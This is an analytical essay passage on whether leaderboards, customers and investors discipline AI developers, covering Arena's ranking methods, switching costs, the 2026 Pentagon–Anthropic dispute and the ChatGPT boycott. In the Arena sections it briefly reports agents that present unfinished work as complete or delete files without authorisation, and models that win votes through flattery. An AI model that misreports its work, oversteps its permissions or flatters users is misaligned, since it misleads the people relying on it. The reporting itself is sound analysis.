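Long answers with headings and bullet points may look thorough even when they are wrong. Arena tries to correct for this with *style control*, which adds features such as length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation. Because each model's answers vary in length, the calculation can estimate how much length alone affects votes and remove that effect from the model's score.

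Suppose one model wins 60 percent of its comparisons with another, a lead of about 70 points, and its answers are twice as long. If votes across the whole site show that doubling the length adds 49 points, the adjusted lead is 21 points, or a win rate of 53 percent.

The style adjustment can be too harsh, because a longer answer may deserve to win if it contains more useful information. It also corrects only for the features it measures, so a developer could still gain from a warm tone or unwarranted confidence. In August 2025, Arena made unadjusted scores the default again for its ranking of search tools, because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there.

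Some influences on votes are unrelated to the answers. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases in the same way as it does for style.

Factual errors are a more serious problem. When Arena added an optional factuality score in July 2026, it acknowledged that votes may not reflect whether an answer is true, because checking claims is slow. It used AI agents to search the web for evidence on more than 2 million claims that models had made in real conversations. In ordinary chats, 87 percent of the claims were true, and the average answer contained five. If errors occur independently, an answer with five claims would have about a 50 percent chance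 of including a false one.

Models that voters liked were only slightly more factual than others. Arena also found that nearly all providers' models had become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's had become steadily more factual. Anthropic's models were generally more popular than OpenAI's newest ones, but less factual. This is what one would expect if votes reward qualities people can see, though a weak correlation doesn't show that popularity made any model less accurate.

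Arena lets users make factuality count for 25 percent of a model's score, but this option is off by default, so the main ranking still depends on votes alone.

It's harder to tell whether voters reward flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggest that flattery could win votes on Arena, but Naveed and Fain's suggest that a developer would gain little by making a model more flattering than it already is. Some requests, such as one for a working web page, also give the model little to flatter. And a voter who sees a flattering answer next to a candid one may notice what the flattering one leaves out, which a ChatGPT user who sees only one answer would not.

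Refusals are a clearer case, because Arena notes that uninformative ones do badly with voters even though they contain no false claims. That is fair when the request is harmless. But if somebody asks for a convincing scam email, a model that writes it will probably beat one that declines, and the person who receives the email doesn't get to vote.

### Other rankings, and who pays for them

Arena has also begun to rank models by how well they do real work. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, assigns models at random to people's tasks, such as fixing software or writing a report. The signals it collects include whether the user marked the task a success, whether the user praised or complained, and whether the model invented tools that don't exist (Arena, 2026).

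Rankings in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) can differ sharply from those based on votes. On 22 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points but was eighth in the text ranking. It cost $33.11 for a typical task, compared with $2.13 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at the same effort setting, so the highest-scoring model on the index may not be the best purchase.

Signals from real work can create bad incentives too. Until September 2026, one of Arena's measures gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn this credit, and one that got everything right earned none. Arena has changed the measure so that getting things right the first time counts.

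Arena has also found that some agents present unfinished work as complete, and users who don't notice may praise them for it. In October, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which is meant to detect this problem and unauthorised actions such as deleting files. It compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. xAI's Grok 4.7 was among the highest scorers, although xAI had received an F in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The two results are compatible, because a company can build an agent that doesn't delete files without permission and still do little to prepare for catastrophic risks.

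Experts could judge answers better than the general public, but the votes in Arena's Expert ranking come from whoever made the request. The ranking is limited to the 5.5 percent of requests that need the most specialised knowledge. The people who make these requests may know more than the average user, but a patient with a detailed question about a rare disease still can't tell whether the answer is sound.

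Surge AI, one of Arena's harshest critics, has a commercial interest in the argument because it offers its own tests of professional skills. On its test of the specialised charts that doctors, engineers and traders use, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.2 percent, although only five points separated them in Arena's text ranking. Arena's ranking could still be right, since few people need help with such charts in everyday chat.

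Another option is to look at which models people pay to use. Sacra's *Developer Routing Eclipses Arena Rankings* points out that OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, can show where developers keep sending their traffic after considering price, speed and reliability. A developer whose software keeps failing has a reason to switch models. But usage also reflects discounts and habit, and it doesn't measure harm to outsiders.

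Arena has become a substantial business. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports a third round in October. Since September 2025, the company has sold detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Arena (2026) put its annualized run rate, recent revenue scaled up to a year, at $100 million in June.

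Arena's clients include companies that it ranks. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its evaluations to improve their models. Because the public casts the votes, Arena can't directly raise a client's score, but it decides how much private testing to allow, how often each model appears and which adjustments to make by default. However, investors value the company at $3.1 billion largely because people trust its rankings, so it has a lot to lose if someone catches it favouring a client. Arena has published its ranking software and some of its data, which makes favouritism easier to detect, but outsiders can't see the scores from private tests that developers choose not to release.

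### How an Arena vote differs from a ballot

Voters in an election know which party has been in office and have lived with the results for years. An Arena voter sees one exchange and doesn't know whose model wrote it. This anonymity keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, but also reputation. Someone who is angry that OpenAI took months to report a breach can't vote against OpenAI on Arena, because they don't know which answer is OpenAI's. A developer therefore can't lose rank for skipping a safety test unless the effects show up in the answers.

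Citizens have to live under the government they elect, while an Arena voter may never use the winning model again. A voter comparing chatbots out of curiosity loses nothing by rewarding a confident mistake, and has little reason to check the answer. Customers who trust the ranking suffer most of the harm from a bad choice. Arena's voters are also self-selected, and people who use the site more can vote more often.

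A developer that privately tests 27 versions is like a party that holds 27 secret trial elections and nominates whichever candidate does best. Real parties use polls similarly, but their candidates then have to govern, and voters eventually see how well they do. Maskin and Tirole's model requires voters to learn the truth in time, and whether Arena's voters do depends on the request. A voter who asked for a web page can open it and see whether it works, but one who asked a legal question usually can't check the answer before voting. Arena found that models were least factual on legal and government topics.

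## How easily customers can change provider

Customers can learn from a ranking that another model would serve them better, or from a news report that their developer has been careless, but the developer loses nothing unless they can switch. The share of customers who leave, s in the discipline condition, depends partly on the *switching cost*, which is the money, time, data or habits a customer loses by changing provider.

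Suppose a firm thinks a more careful supplier would be worth an extra $2,000 a month, but moving its software would take $30,000 of engineers' time. Switching pays off only if the firm stays with the new supplier for more than 15 months. Better models appear every few months, so the firm may expect to switch again before then, and therefore stay with a supplier it distrusts.

### Consumers

A ChatGPT subscriber can cancel in a few minutes and open a free account with a rival. The obstacles to switching are less visible. People get used to one chatbot, and it may have stored months of details about their work, health or family. Some are attached to a particular model, as the protests over GPT-4o showed, and can't get it from another provider.

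A developer that wants its rivals' customers has a reason to make switching easier. Anthropic, for example, offers a memory-import tool for Claude, in which users ask their old chatbot to write out what it has stored about them and paste the text into Claude. This can carry over facts such as a nut allergy, but not the old model's manner, and the old chatbot may leave some facts out.

The law makes switching a little easier. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company, and to pass it to another company. Under official guidance, this right doesn't extend to what the company has inferred, so it is more likely to cover a user's messages than a profile the chatbot has built from them. The new provider also has no duty to accept the data.

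Defaults matter most for people who never chose a provider. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) notes that Apple chose to partner with Google for its AI models. An iPhone owner who objects to Google's conduct may not know that a feature on the phone uses Google's technology, and only Apple can change the supplier. Google therefore faces much more pressure from Apple than from individual owners.

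The main studies of demand for AI models cover business use, so they provide little evidence of how often consumers switch. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT provides more evidence.

### Developers who build on a model

Software developers usually reach a model through an API, and changing models can take a single line of code. Services like OpenRouter, called routers, make it even easier. An Axios reporter started using a DeepSeek model through a router in under 30 seconds (*Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, 2026).

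The work of changing provider comes after the switch, when a team has to rerun its tests and rewrite the prompts that fail. The team wrote those prompts by trial and error on the old model, and the rest of its software relies on answers in a certain form. That software may break if the new model formats dates differently or refuses a request that the old one accepted.

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47 percent of their companies had replaced the model in a working application. Of these, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent needed more than a month. Only 13 percent found it almost effortless. The survey covered any change of model, so a move from one Claude model to the next, with no change of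 provider, would count. It also did not measure how much effort companies expected when they decided not to switch.

Customers on OpenRouter can switch between models about as easily as possible. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) followed daily use of 249 models there from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not visibly change, so customers seemed to be moving from one Anthropic model to another. Claude 3.7 also stayed more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) against Gemini's $1.25, and scored 60 percent on a coding test against Gemini's 73 percent. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the tests missed, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools,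 but he can't tell which from his data.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and found a much less settled market. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point that year. The ten most popular models in December had about 60 percent of the traffic, and none of them had existed in February.

In a growing market, market shares can change quickly even when customers stay loyal. Suppose a developer handles 50 of 100 requests. If the market doubles and all the new requests go to its rivals, its share falls to 25 percent without any customer leaving. Traffic on OpenRouter grew about fivefold during the three months Fradkin studied, so a falling share there is weak evidence that customers left.

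The OpenRouter studies also probably overstate how freely most customers change provider, because people who sign up for a router want to be able to switch. Programming accounts for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent traffic, and many of its customers are young companies. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter has just under 1 percent of the market for running language models.

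### Large organisations

Switching takes more work for a large company. Before staff can give a new model confidential data, a security team may need to check where the data goes and how long the supplier keeps it. Buying through a cloud company that has already passed this check can save time. Demirer and colleagues note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, so a firm that already uses one of these clouds may be able to add them without approving a new supplier.

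Contracts seem to be less of an obstacle to changing provider than one might expect. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, which tracks which businesses pay for AI, writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that, from what he has heard from businesses that signed or saw such deals, contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are "not particularly restrictive" and customers have more bargaining power. This evidence is secondhand, but it fits how Anthropic charges. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), Anthropic's share filing showed that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, which customers can reduce without cancelling anything.

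Agents may raise switching costs again. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes businesses building AI into repeatable, multistep tasks. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to process an insurance claim, and a new model has a 98 percent chance of handling each step as the old one did. The whole task will then run as before only about 67 percent of the time, and someone has to check whether the other third went better or worse.

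How much revenue a developer loses when customers leave depends largely on whether its biggest buyers are among them. Ramp found that 1 percent of the firms in its data account for 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If every other firm left, the two developers would lose only a fifth of their revenue from the firms in the data. The biggest spenders probably have the most software to rewrite if they switch, but they also have the engineers to do it.

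### When the supplier can leave first

Some business customers compete with their supplier. Cursor, for example, sells a coding tool that relied largely on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Brookings points out that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, which could cover applications as well as rival models. Google and OpenAI forbid using their services or output to develop competing models.

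Anthropic has enforced its terms. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was about to buy, and later OpenAI itself, which had been comparing Claude with its own models. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

The developer can then threaten to cut off the customer. A startup that depends on Claude and competes with Claude Code has good reason not to criticise Anthropic in public, so Anthropic may not hear complaints from a customer who knows its models unusually well. Brookings argues that such cut-offs may fail as long as rivals offer equally good models and Chinese developers offer cheap open ones. But the few leading American developers could all exclude the same customer. Brookings favours a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but doubts that current US antitrust law provides one or that Congress will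 pass one.

### Using several providers at once

Customers can protect themselves by multi-homing. How common this is depends on what researchers count.

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 323 people, which found that 80 percent of the organisations using generative AI used more than one model. Only 0.5 percent of the people on the mailing list gave usable answers, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The researchers disclosed that Farronato had since joined an Anthropic advisory council and that the others had advised technology firms, including Microsoft.

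Demirer and colleagues found in records from Microsoft's Azure cloud that slightly more than half of the firms there used a single model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of those that used several sent more than 90 percent of their traffic to one, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they were experimenting with the others. But nearly all of this use was of OpenAI's models. A firm using two versions of GPT would count as using several models, while a firm that used one version on Azure and bought Claude from Amazon might not. The Azure figures are therefore weak evidence about switching between developers.

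Ramp's data distinguish between developers. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), they cover more than 85,000 US businesses and count any payment for AI in a month. Inc. Russia notes that they can miss free accounts and employees' personal subscriptions. Ramp's customers are also more digital than most firms, and Ramp has a stake in the subject because it launched its own router in August 2026 (Ramp, 2026).

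Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 79 percent of Anthropic's customers in its sample also paid OpenAI in January 2026. Businesses can leave a developer, and about 4 percent of each developer's business customers cancelled per month. If that rate held and nobody came back, 39 percent would be gone within a year.

Ramp concluded from the similar cancellation rates that businesses weren't replacing OpenAI with Anthropic. The rates alone can't prove this, because they don't show where departing customers went, but they do limit how many of Anthropic's new customers could have come from OpenAI. About 1.5 percent of all businesses in the sample canceled OpenAI. To replace its own losses and grow as it did, Anthropic had to gain about 3.5 percent. Even if every business that left OpenAI had gone to Anthropic, they would have been only about two-fifths of its new customers.

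In September, at least 28.5 percent of businesses in the sample paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, up from 16 percent in January. That minimum follows because 43.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, while only 55.9 percent paid for any AI. Ramp had thought businesses might eventually settle on one supplier, but they had not done so by September.

A firm that uses two AI developers has already done much of the work of leaving either one, because its security team has approved both and its engineers know how both models behave. Its threat to leave is more believable as a result, but it is also less likely to leave completely. If a tenth of a developer's customers object to something it did and each moves a fifth of its work elsewhere, the developer's revenue falls by only 2 percent.

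A developer may not notice a small protest by its customers. Freedom Bunker reports that spending on Anthropic's tokens by businesses in Ramp's data fell 13 percent in September 2026, even though the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose slightly that month. When spending changes that much, a 2 percent loss from a protest would look like ordinary variation unless the customers explained their reasons.

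### What makes customers move

Price affects which provider customers choose, but less than the ease of switching would suggest. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model on OpenRouter. A 10 percent lower price was associated with about 11 percent more traffic, partly because OpenRouter's software automatically chose cheaper hosts. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they received only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025.

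Businesses that want to save money often stay with the same developer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some have made cheaper models the default for their staff, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet models were driving the growth in use. A developer loses revenue when a customer moves to its cheaper model, but it keeps the customer. Spending through routers hasn't clearly replaced spending on the big developers either. Ramp's *Why low-cost AI models haven’t slowed down American AI companies* found that the firms spending through routers were also spending more on closed American models.

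Customers seem to move faster in response to new capabilities. In Fradkin's data, use of a successful new model jumped at release and settled within weeks. But a launch often changes several things at once. xAI gained a large share of OpenRouter's traffic in late August 2025 with Grok Code Fast 1, which it promoted as fast and cheap, and the traffic data don't show how much of the gain came from speed and how much from price.

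During an outage, a router can send requests to another provider and return them when the first one recovers, so the developer may lose an afternoon's revenue but no customers. Longer problems don't necessarily drive businesses away either. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's index for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Yet *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* mentions that a shortage of computing power had recently degraded Anthropic's service. Anthropic might have grown faster without the shortage.

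There is less evidence that businesses leave over conduct. Joseph Perla, founder of the router company TrustedRouter, told Axios that people were moving to it "because they don't like what Anthropic is becoming". He gave no numbers, and he profits when people switch from Anthropic to his company. Axios attributed the growth of routing mainly to concern about costs, along with a wish to keep company data away from the frontier developers. That wish protects the customer's own secrets rather than the public, though it may look like a judgment on a developer's conduct.

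None of these datasets records why a customer moved. A researcher could look for a drop in use after a scandal, but would have to rule out price cuts, new models and outages around the same time, and few weeks pass without at least one of these. A router could test the effect of conduct more directly by showing a random half of its customers a notice about a developer's safety incident, then comparing where the two halves sent their requests.

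## The Pentagon dispute and the ChatGPT boycott of 2026

In late February 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cut off Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for two purposes. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same day, and within two days many consumers were deleting ChatGPT because OpenAI seemed to restrict its model too little. The department and these consumers were thus punishing developers for opposite reasons.

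### What the Pentagon asked for

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

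Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the company refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each refusal. He objected to mass surveillance partly because some of it is legal, so a promise to stay within the law wouldn't prevent it. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved because he thought current models weren't reliable enough to run them, though he thought such weapons might one day be essential.

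On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
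|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the designation and tells defence contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic; OpenAI reaches its agreement |
| 28 February | OpenAI publishes some of its terms; ChatGPT uninstalls surge |
| 2 March | OpenAI announces additional terms |
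| 3 March | Hegseth issues the formal designation |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives it |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. Reports give different dates for the designation because Hegseth announced it four days before he issued it, and Anthropic received the letter a day after that. They also differ on the date of OpenAI's deal because the company reached it on 27 February but described it the next day.

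### The case for letting the government decide

The department denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the military didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The argument was therefore largely about who would interpret the limits. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous". Anthropic told the magazine that legal wording in the department's latest offer would let it disregard the safeguards at will.

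The department also had a practical worry that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government gave the court two examples. Claude had declined to help researchers at an agency with some of their questions, and Anthropic had told the government that an operation the military might carry out would violate the company's terms.

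Both are open to dispute. The first appears to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The second is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued more broadly that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves the military unsure what it can rely on. Another argument for the department's position is that Americans can vote out a president who abuses surveillance, but not Amodei. However, voters can punish only what they find out about, and much of what the military does with AI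 is secret.

Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the handover. It went to court over the further penalties.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. It listed three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

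The contract nevertheless allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read alone, that clause would not apply to a use for which the department's own policy required no human control. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes could not loosen it. The published extract gives the date of one directive on autonomous weapons and names several surveillance laws, but it doesn't state that later changes to them would have no effect.

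OpenAI relied more on its technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. It also runs its own safety systems, including programs that look for forbidden uses. Its employees with security clearances help oversee the work.

A system that can block requests could protect people better than Anthropic's arrangement did. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions existed only on paper, because the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. But a system that can block a request can also fail a soldier during an operation, which is what the department said it feared from Claude. That makes this fear alone a weaker explanation for the different treatment of the two companies.

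Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic turned down, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If so, OpenAI soon felt the need to improve it. The wording added on 2 March bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had described. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the new terms cover only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so they may not cover information about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else.

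OpenAI said that it and the department had added the wording to clarify their shared principles. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* attributes the change to the consumer backlash, though it describes the promised safeguards as leaving obvious loopholes. The change came three days after the deal and two days after users began leaving in unusual numbers, which supports TechSpot's explanation. If the backlash was the cause, this is a clear case of sanctioning. But OpenAI may also have been worried about its own staff, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court later in March.

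### What consumers did

TechSpot, citing the market research firm Sensor Tower, reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by about 295 percent on 28 February compared with the day before. Claude's downloads rose by 37 percent one day and 51 percent the next, roughly doubling over the two days. Claude became the most popular free app in the US App Store.

These percentages are changes in how many people acted on a given day, not shares of all users. Suppose ChatGPT had 50 million app users in the US and 50,000 of them deleted it on an ordinary day. A rise of 295 percent would bring that to 197,500. The additional 147,500 deletions would equal 0.3 percent of users, and the surge would have to last 34 days for the additional deletions to reach a tenth of users.

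Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT through its website. Download rankings also exaggerate the shift to Claude, because many people who wanted ChatGPT already had it on their phones. Claude could therefore overtake ChatGPT in new downloads while remaining far behind in use.

The QuitGPT campaign asked people to leave ChatGPT for good. It has claimed 1.5 million participants in one count and 2.5 million in another. In June, Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported the campaign's figure of 700,000 pledges to cancel. These are all QuitGPT's own counts, and they evidently measure different things. A person can pledge to cancel and then forget, and someone with a free account has no payment to stop.

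The protesters also had other complaints. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described concern about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. Everything-PR News reported the pledges alongside a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. Some people who left may have cared more about that donation than about autonomous weapons.

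Still, the response counts against the prediction that customers won't leave over harm to strangers. It probably helped that leaving was easy, since a casual ChatGPT user could get much the same service from Claude for free. Americans could also imagine being targets of mass surveillance themselves, so they had a personal reason to object to it.

### How ChatGPT and Claude did afterwards

The boycott didn't stop ChatGPT from growing. XYZ.pl's *ChatGPT ma już miliard użytkowników. Inne chatboty AI także zyskują nowych klientów* reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May, up 62 percent from a year earlier, while Claude's monthly users rose 640 percent.

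Claude's percentage growth is much larger partly because it started with far fewer users. ChatGPT must have gained about 380 million users in that year. At its own growth rate, Claude would have needed to start with about 60 million users to gain as many. Sensor Tower analyst Abe Yousef attributed the growth of ChatGPT's rivals to better models and more positive market sentiment. Weeks of headlines also gave Claude free publicity, and some new users may have come out of curiosity rather than approval.

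The boycott could have had a lasting effect that these totals don't show. Even if all 2.5 million participants claimed by QuitGPT had left permanently, they would be only 0.25 percent of a billion users. Someone who moved most of their questions to Claude but opened ChatGPT once a month would count as a user of both. The totals also don't measure how many people who installed Claude that weekend kept using it, or how many subscriptions either company gained or lost.

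In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI among the businesses in Ramp's data, but it had already been growing quickly in January, before the dispute became a crisis.

### What the government could take away

Anthropic could afford to lose the department as a customer. Their agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year, or about 2 percent of the company's 2025 revenue. Amodei said Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A smaller developer might have found it harder to hold out.

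About 417,000 people paying $20 a month would bring in $100 million a year, as much as Anthropic could have earned from its defence agreement. The boycott would have cost OpenAI about that much if 60 percent of QuitGPT's 700,000 pledges came from subscribers who really left and stayed away for a year. OpenAI didn't give a value for its own contract when it announced the terms, so we can't tell whether the contract brought in enough to cover the lost subscriptions.

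Hegseth's order to defence contractors was a much bigger threat than the loss of the agreement. He declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military and also sell access to Claude, so the order, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from its main routes to business customers.

The government later retreated from this position in court, and JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* concluded that the statement had no legal effect. The formal letter was also narrower than the announcement. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

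Anthropic told the courts that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These estimates may be too high, since the company was seeking urgent help from the courts. But contractors might have dropped Claude out of fear before any court had decided whether they had to.

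### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In March, Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the wider ban but said the department could still stop using Claude and switch to other providers. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. In September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

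| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld |

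Lin thought the government's behaviour undermined its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. Right after announcing the ban, the department kept negotiating and wrote "we are very close here". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

The D.C. Circuit asked a different legal question, which did not require it to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The judges held that the department could treat a supplier's attempt to restrict the use of its model as a supply-chain risk in itself, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that they also accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no control over the model afterwards.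 Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, so this reasoning could apply well beyond the two uses that Anthropic and the department disputed.

For now, the department can exclude Claude from its contracts, but the broader bans remain blocked. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

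### What other developers might learn

Seventeen former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit that its ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Litigation can deter developers even if they win, since Anthropic has already been fighting the designation for more than eight months.

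A developer with an unusually good product has some protection. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The government kept discussing possible uses of a later model, Claude Mythos, and by June the NSA was reportedly using it for offensive cyber operations, according to TechSpot. Anthropic could risk refusing partly because the government still wanted its product, so a developer with an ordinary model may not get the same treatment.

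The consumer response offers less protection than it might seem to, because it depended on heavy publicity. The president, the defence secretary and the heads of two well-known companies argued in public about surveillance and autonomous weapons during a bitter political period. In terms of the discipline condition, q was close to 1. Most safety decisions, such as how long to test a model, attract far less attention. Consumers also had no way to test Anthropic's argument that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and were reacting to what the companies had agreed to permit.

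Publicity also affected which company was punished. OpenAI was one of several companies to sign agreements with the Pentagon, and xAI had reportedly accepted the same terms, but the boycott was named after ChatGPT, the most famous chatbot, and targeted it.

In an ordinary negotiation, a buyer who wants a restriction removed knows exactly what the developer has refused and can take its money elsewhere. Consumers who would want the restriction kept usually don't know that anyone is discussing it. If Anthropic had quietly accepted Hegseth's clause in January, it would have kept the department's business, and few of the people who installed Claude on 28 February would have had any reason to be angry.

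## Whether investors reward or punish safety

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but neither it nor OpenAI could easily do without investors. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic roughly broke even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. But it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The Anthropic figures are the company's own, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

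Firms in a mature industry already earn the profit m in the discipline condition, but Anthropic's is still mostly a forecast. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share, which valued its outstanding shares at $1.1 trillion. At its second-quarter rate of profit, Anthropic would take about 280 years to earn that much.

Investors also affect r, because a developer has to discount future profit at roughly the return investors demand. In the earlier example, a rate of 10 percent made the developer's future profit worth 100. If a scandal makes investors demand 12.5 percent, that value falls to 80. The risk of losing 20 gives the developer a reason to be careful. After a scandal, however, it has only 80 left to protect, so the threat of losing customers deters it less.

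### What shareholders can lose

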